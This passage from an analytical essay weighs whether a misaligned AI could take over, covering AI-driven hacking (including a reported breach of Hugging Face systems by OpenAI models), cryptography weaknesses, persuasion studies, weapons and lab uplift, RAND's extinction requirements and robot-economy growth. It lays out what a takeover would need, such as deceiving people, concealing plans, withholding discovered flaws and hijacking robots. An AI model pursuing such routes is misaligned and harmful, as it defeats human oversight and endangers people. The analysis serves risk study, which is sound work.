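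According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited number of internal datasets and some credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face's own AI helped spot the attack. Other AI agents then took hours to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, a job that would usually take people days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible.

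The models had an advantage at first. They broke into a company with security staff and AI monitoring and obtained what they were looking for, but then lost their access. An AI seeking lasting control would have had to keep that access while people searched for the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and called in outside specialists. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner and prevented the hack.

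Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. The attacker didn't have this problem, so a defender may have to use a weaker model than the attacker's, even when better ones exist and their makers would like to help.

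### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On November 2 it stood as follows.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
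| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a repair | 629 |

Only about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a known repair. The gap between possible flaws found and repairs completed had been growing. About two months earlier, when Garrity looked at the figures, Anthropic was reporting 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs. Since then, its models had found about 11,800 more possible flaws, and maintainers had completed 208 more repairs. Some repairs go uncounted because maintainers don't announce them, but a repair protects only the people who install it.

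People now do most of the slow work. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Companies that own their code can move much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for such companies, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

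Defenders were already falling behind before Mythos Preview. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the average time to fix a flaw completely had risen from 32 to 43 days, while the typical organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the year to October 2025, the latest that Verizon's data cover, software flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in the survey's 19 years.

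Attackers don't yet seem to have gained much from the software flaws AI has helped find. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 1,061 such flaws and could confirm that attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, hardly more than in earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had risen 45 percent in six months. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 to 80 days, and attackers had used almost a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day of publication, too early for routine patching to help. Garrity concluded that better models would probably help defenders more than attackers for now.

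His figures cover a period when few attackers could have had anything like Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it couldn't predict this, because Mythos Preview was such a large advance. At the start of November, about 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no known fix.

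In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter that described a limited "defenders' window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported their warning that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now used online while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so developers have to replace the cryptographic method rather than correct a program. The companies told the US government before the announcement and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in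 online finance. The US National Security Agency nevertheless called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Cryptographers have already developed replacements, called post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The newly found weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish adopting such standards in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer. The new standards also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored in the hope of decrypting them later.

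AI may find weaknesses in the replacements too. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still choosing its new methods and can drop a weak one before anybody depends on it. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on, which would leave nothing to switch to.

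The discoveries gave OpenAI and Anthropic an advantage over almost everyone else, because they knew of weaknesses in systems that others still trusted. They warned the government. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research. The companies argued that suspending it wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Defenders benefit only if the first to find a weakness tells them about it. A misaligned AI doing most of a company's research, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, might find one and not report it.

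### Is software becoming easier to defend?

Mozilla has started to do what Buterin predicts, finding flaws in its Firefox browser before attackers do. It used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

This shows that AI can help developers greatly, but also suggests that a slightly weaker AI than the attacker's may not be enough. A defender who had relied on Opus 4.6 would probably have missed many flaws that an attacker with Mythos Preview could find, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If each new model finds many flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will need models about as good as their attackers'. If stronger models find fewer and fewer new flaws, Buterin is probably right, and a defender could safely be some way behind. Firefox could be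 a useful test, because Mozilla can search its code again with each new model and count the flaws that earlier models missed.

Formal verification could make the quality of the attacker's AI matter less. If a proof shows that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, even a superintelligence can't find one, unless the proof's assumptions are wrong. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified seL4, the small core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code, and a modern browser has millions. AI that can prove difficult theorems could enormously reduce the work required.

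Buterin's warning about incomplete definitions of "secure" would still apply. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green points out that human experts often have to check a theorem's statement even when a computer can check its proof. The evidence so far supports Buterin's account of how defenders could gain an advantage, but it doesn't yet show that they will. The growing backlog of repairs fits Schneier's prediction that a dangerous period would come first.

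### Forecasts and simulated crises

Strategy has no test as direct as breaking into a computer, so researchers test parts of it, such as forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI models the same questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It expected models to catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued.

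Models have improved greatly since then, so they may already have caught up with trained people. To refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about forecasting, they would have to forecast much better than trained people. A strategist also has to choose what to do, which requires forecasting the results of several plans, only one of which will be tried.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about what their opponents believed. In nearly all the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave in, even when it was losing badly.

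The models' reasoning was sophisticated, but it isn't clear that they were good strategists. Real leaders have sometimes done well by making concessions. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A leader who refused to concede anything would have missed that deal. Payne's models also played only against one another, so we can't tell from the games whether any of them would have beaten an experienced human.

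An older AI, Meta's Cicero, did compete against people. In 2022 Meta reported that it had played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents were trying to win, but the game had fixed rules and a clear score, and most of the players didn't know that one of them was a machine.

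### Freelance work and a newsroom shop

AI has recently become much better at long jobs that people have to judge. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The professionals still did better on most projects, but a 16-fold increase in 13 months is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly even where a computer can't check the answer.

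A freelance project still differs from a struggle for power because the client wants the work to succeed. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described a version of Claude that Anthropic had set up to run a vending machine in the newspaper's newsroom, where it chose the stock and set the prices. The journalists, who didn't want it to succeed, talked it into giving things away, including a PlayStation, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and might not be fooled so easily. But a test with cooperative clients would not have revealed this weakness, and an AI trying to take over a country would meet many people who wanted it to fail.

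### Persuasion

In politics, AI's clearest advantage over people is persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is stronger evidence than that from the small requests Kapoor and Narayanan criticised, because the AI beat experts at their own job. But many people are willing to give money to a good cause, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade an official to commit treason.

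Hidden persuasion seems much harder than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

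Attention may explain part of the difference. Someone in an open debate hears the best arguments all at once, while someone asking a chatbot for help with other things may hear only an occasional remark. People who know they are being persuaded can also protect themselves by looking for the other side's arguments or asking another AI, as Buterin recommends.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 combines the two. It openly recommends what it wants but hides its reasons, and officials take the advice because they trust it. Neither study tested this. Velez and colleagues' result suggests that an AI couldn't change a whole population's politics just by slipping opinions into everyday conversations. That is much less reassuring about a few dozen officials who ask an AI what to do for hours a day and act on its answers.

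### Why feedback is quicker in hacking

An AI improves at a task much faster if it can try many times and find out how well it did. A hacking agent gets almost immediate feedback on whether it has broken in. The result of an attack on a cipher can be just as clear. Green notes that anyone can check the full attack on HAWK by running it against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A developer running one-hour attacks back to back on each of 1,000 practice networks could collect and automatically score 24,000 results a day.

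Suppose instead that an AI advises a government on an alliance, and the effects take four years to appear. The developer gets one result in that time, and nobody can tell whether the advice was good or the country was lucky, because nobody can rerun those years with different advice. Conditions also change between one war or election and the next, so a lesson from one may be wrong for another.

Developers could try to get around this by training on history. They could show a model what people knew in the past, ask what would happen next and score its answers against the record. This gives thousands of quick results and may produce excellent forecasters, provided the model doesn't already know how events turned out. But the record shows only what followed the decisions leaders made, so developers can't use it to score a strategy that no leader tried.

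A model could try any number of strategies in simulated crises. Chess programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, which worked because practice games have the same rules as real ones. But a model trained on games like Payne's would learn to beat simulated leaders. If they were more stubborn than real leaders, or easier to deceive, extensive training would reinforce strategies poorly suited to real crises.

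This suggests that AI will become superhuman at different parts of politics at different times. It should improve fastest where results come quickly, such as winning an argument or predicting next month's vote, and the evidence on persuasion fits this. Plans that take years to succeed or fail should be much harder to learn. Some of the reasoning that AI learns from science, business and programming may carry over to such plans, though nobody yet knows how much.

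Slow feedback is a problem for human strategists too. A head of government might face only a few serious crises in a career, and historians may still disagree about the results decades later. An AI could therefore plan better than people do while still being far from perfect. Wide deployment would also give it far more experience than any human strategist. If 100,000 companies took an AI's advice on prices, hiring and negotiations, its developer could learn from all their results every quarter, many of them from contests with rivals.

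## Weapons, factories and the pace of the physical world

The third ability that *AI 2027* names is weapons development, where feedback usually comes much more slowly than in hacking. Once a weapon is designed, someone still has to produce it, test it and get it to its target.

Superior intelligence shortens design most, because design is mainly thinking. It can shorten testing where a simulation is accurate enough to replace a physical trial. Good planning can also speed up production, but only as far as the available materials and machines allow. Delivery depends largely on who controls the aircraft, launchers and networks, so an AI would gain more there from hacking or persuasion than from engineering.

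The atomic bomb shows that design can be a small part of making a weapon. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, accounted for about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, while the plants that made the uranium and plutonium took more than 80 percent. In the 1960s another American weapons laboratory, Livermore, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. An AI that could do the same in an afternoon would still need the plutonium to build it. Production limited the American arsenal even between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb.

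Biological weapons need much less material, so expertise matters more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to make them failed.

| Weapon | Main limit | What superior intelligence would save |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | Expertise | Nearly all the work, since copies are free and networks deliver them |
| Biological weapons | Expertise and practical skill | Much of the planning, but not the laboratory work |
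| Drones and missiles | Factories and components | Design time and some production time |
| Nuclear weapons | Materials that only heavy industry can make | Little, unless the AI gains control of existing weapons |

An AI could also strengthen an army without building anything. In a note to the race ending, the AI Futures Project lists five ways Agent-5 might help the American military. Two are new kinds of drone, and the other three use Agent-5 itself for intelligence, command and espionage. Those three uses need computing power and access to military systems, which the generals could grant in a day.

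### Help in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026). The researcher then worked with Active Site, a nonprofit, to test whether AI models' knowledge of biology would help beginners in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models. The main set of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it. That is about four people compared with five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few people finishing, only a very large benefit would have shown up on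 this measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, which suggests a modest benefit but was not statistically significant.

AI helped much more when the work was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than with the novices, who didn't know how to get the best results from them.

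The laboratory result is reassuring about amateurs using 2025 models, but much less so about a superintelligence, which could hire trained biologists. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even basic university training may help people get more from AI, because it lets them ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Some researchers also doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complicated chemistry needed to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed without an expert present, but not how often such people fail, and chemistry may be a poor guide to biology.

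An AI could use an automated laboratory instead of relying on human hands. Such laboratories exist, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that they work only within limits and can't do general scientific work unattended. In microscopy, for example, how well a model answered questions about the subject didn't reliably predict how well it would do the work.

Choosing the right experiment is difficult too. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, mostly using real results. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. MIRI may be right that a superintelligence would plan its experiments better and need fewer of them, but today's models can't be relied on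 to do so.

### Why a new drug takes years

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

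Insilico had chosen the molecule by early 2021, after less than 18 months' work. If regulators approve it in 2029 or 2030, the steps after design will have taken about nine years. An AI that found the molecule instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about a seventh. Better AI could save a lot of time by predicting which drugs will fail, since most drugs that enter human trials fail. But doctors would still have to give the remaining drugs to patients and wait for the results.

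*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, but that progress will speed up less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Mathematics and computer science should speed up most, because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation.

An AI trying to take power would avoid much of the delay that drug companies face, because it wouldn't need a regulator to approve a secret weapon or have to show that the weapon was safe. But it would still need to know that the weapon worked, and it would need the weapon to work more reliably than a drug does. A drug that helps half the patients can be worth selling, but a surprise attack that disabled half the AI's opponents would warn the rest. Thorough tests would make failure less likely, but they would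 also give people more chances to discover the plan.

In *AI 2027* the AI mostly doesn't have to evade regulation, because governments remove it. New medicines in 2028 go through the US Food and Drug Administration faster than ever before, though this is still "excruciatingly slow" by the standards of the AI that invented them. Weapons factories in the special economic zones don't have to wait for approval. Regulators can slow an AI down only while their governments let them, and an arms race gives governments a reason to stop letting them.

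### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a three-person team that studied whether AI could kill everyone. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if people survived it.

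They examined three routes to extinction and could find no plausible way for an AI to cause it with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they thought the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

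The third route was to heat the planet. Vermeer's team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. This route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team called it a "true extinction threat" but weren't sure what AI would contribute. An AI would have to run a huge chemical industry without anyone stopping it.

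The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because the danger is very uncertain and people value the benefits.

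In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has met essentially all of these conditions by 2030. RAND and the AI Futures Project therefore agree on much of what an AI would need, but RAND treats the requirements as serious obstacles, while in *AI 2027* people help the AI meet most of them.

Causing extinction also requires much more than gaining control. An AI that only wanted to decide humanity's future would need some control of physical systems and some ability to influence people, but it wouldn't have to want everyone dead or be able to manage without them. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors might still destroy every government that could oppose an AI, along with much of the industry the AI relied on. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is therefore little evidence of whether an AI could use the threat of them to get its way.

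The study also covers only known dangers, so its conclusions don't extend to weapons that nobody has invented. But any new weapon would still have to be made and delivered.

### The industrial explosion

To manage without people, an AI would need a great many robots. Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, and output grows ever faster. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers, as Agent-5 does. Machines then reproduce themselves without human labour, and eventually manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and how natural resources might limit such growth.

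The AI Futures Project offers several comparisons for how quickly a robot economy might double. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, and the fastest-growing countries have sometimes doubled theirs in less than ten. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory, for example, can make about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes, and the building probably weighs well under a million tonnes. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours.

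These comparisons show what physics allows, but they are less useful for predicting what industry will do. Bacteria can copy all their own machinery, but they can't make chips. A car factory doesn't produce another car factory. It makes cars from steel, chips and glass that other factories supply, and those suppliers would have to double as well.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to account for the suppliers. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures on the equipment they own. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and everything it made was reinvested. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

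Growth today is much slower partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. Robots would remove the shortage of workers and could be very cheap. A $30,000 robot that ran day and night in place of workers costing $30 an hour would save $5,040 a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

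Binder assumes AI of roughly human ability, no new technology and the production methods of 2017, so superintelligence could presumably do better. He expects a slow start because hardly any of the necessary robots exist and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

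### Energy, minerals and gearboxes

Binder doesn't think natural resources would stop this growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning much more coal and gas would damage the climate. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so he expects even a large rise in its cost to make little difference.

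New mines are also slow to open. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that major mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time is spent on exploration, permits and finance, which AI and willing governments could speed up. The AI Futures Project expects a robot economy to depend on existing mines at first. By the time the economy outgrows them, it expects superintelligences to have found new ones, perhaps on the seabed.

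Components could be a tighter limit at first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most parts are plentiful, but a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes for its joints, and the world's entire supply of suitable gearboxes would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though companies can convert a car plant in six to ten months.

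Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. In *AI 2027*, the zones reach a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scenario's robots needn't be humanoids. Factories already made about 16 million drones in 2025.

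The estimates also differ in who they assume is in charge. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. The AI Futures Project assumes that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War. At that speed, three years of wartime progress would take about seven months (36/5 ≈ 7). The project calls this a reasonable guess but very uncertain, and there is no precedent for it. Superintelligent managers would avoid some of the delays that human managers cause, but concrete would still take weeks to reach its full strength.

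### From a million robots a month to eight billion

Suppose the zones have 12 million robots at the end of 2028, which is a year's output at the rate they have just reached. To have as many robots as there are people, about 8 billion, they would need

log₂(8,000,000,000 / 12,000,000) ≈ 9.4 doublings.

The attack in *AI 2027* comes about 18 months later, in mid-2030.

| Time to double | Robots after 18 months | Time to reach 8 billion |
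|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34 million | 9.4 years |
| 6 months | 96 million | 4.7 years |
| 3 months | 768 million | 2.3 years |
| 2 months | 6.1 billion | 1.6 years |

Reaching 8 billion in time for the attack would therefore take a doubling roughly every two months. The AI Futures Project assumes slower growth. It puts the doubling time of a fully independent robot economy at about a year in late 2028, and less than that while the zones can trade with everyone else. It also assumes that economic growth speeds up about 32-fold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years, which would cut a doubling time of 20 years to between seven and eight months. At that rate there would be about 60 million robots by mid-2030, fewer than one for every 100 people.

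Matching the human population is only a rough measure of how many robots an AI would need. A robot that never stopped would work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a full-time job. Many people also work to feed, teach and care for other people, and an AI that had killed everyone wouldn't need that work done. It would need enough machines to run mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops, and nobody knows how many that is. Sixty million might be enough if they were versatile, but even 8 billion might be too few if some essential jobs still needed people.

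Jobs that only humans could do would be a bigger problem for an AI that wanted to get rid of people than for economic growth. Binder calculates that if robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the twentieth task. But the AI would still need people to do that task. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep them alive, and they might have some bargaining power if they knew how much it depended on them.

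An AI might not have to build all its own robots, because it could hack existing ones, and AI is already much better at hacking than at manufacturing. In a separate analysis, RAND warns that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Taking over robots wouldn't have achieved much in 2025, since most of the 33 million wheeled robots made that year were vacuum cleaners. The danger would be much greater once companies used capable robots in factories, warehouses and power stations.

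## Leads, rivals and deals between AI systems

An AI that could take over factories and robots would still have to deal with other AIs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors, and its AI makes a deal with the only other contender, a Chinese AI. If no company gets that far ahead, several systems of similar strength might keep one another in check unless they join forces.

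### How far ahead the leader is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was equal to about four months of progress. But OpenAI had already been working on its next model, and about a week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

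A five-point gap is also hard to measure. Epoch's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the gap.

Google's position has changed just as quickly. In mid-August its best model on Epoch's index scored 157.1, about five points behind the leader. Eleven weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then overtook it in November.

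Chinese companies have stayed further back. Epoch AI found that every model to set a record on its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the gap at only 2.7 percent. Both findings can be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored about 3 percent lower than Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but American models had reached Kimi K3's level several months earlier.

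Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier model with the same score to compare. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after the first American model to beat its score and 5.3 months after the last record-holder that scored lower. Epoch's trend line puts the gap at about 5.1 months.

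Models that anyone can download are also fairly close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. A company could therefore have a larger lead than its rivals realise, or discover that a rival has an equally good model.

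### What faster progress does to a lead

If a rival is always four months behind, the gap in ability is whatever the leader has gained in the past four months, so it depends on how fast the leader is improving.

| Leader's rate of progress | Gap after a four-month lag | A similar gap between past models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (recent trend) | 4.7 points | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 28 points a year (twice as fast) | 9.3 points | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 |
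| 140 points a year (ten times as fast) | 47 points | GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 |

In an intelligence explosion, a company only a few months behind could therefore have a system far too weak to compete. The last row assumes that the index would still be meaningful at such levels, and nobody knows whether it would. The gap would also shrink again if progress slowed, because the rival would keep improving until it reached the same limit. The leader would then have had about four months to make its advantage permanent, which is plenty of time for hacking but not much for building factories.

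Progress already seems to have sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In findings published on November 5, 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

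METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers and doesn't yet replace them. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

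The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress again. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

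Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing the causes of the acceleration "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Leading developers evidently think rivals could copy at least part of what they are doing.

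The public scores are consistent with METR's estimate. Between June and November, the record on Epoch's index rose from 162.5 to 174, an annual rate of about 28 points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if that rate is right, Fable 5.2's five-point lead was equal to only about two months of progress. OpenAI's quick response also suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up. If all the leading companies speed up at a similar rate, they can stay close together while the companies behind them fall further back in ability.

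The lag could grow if the leader stopped rivals from using its best tools. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked people from using it to develop other frontier models. The company at first hid these safeguards from users, but disclosed them after an outcry. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* explains that such limits could give the leader an advantage because today's best model is the main tool for building tomorrow's. Anthropic said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead. Rivals with equally good models would lose little, so such restrictions would be most effective at preserving a lead that was already large.

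### What earlier conquerors and monopolists could do

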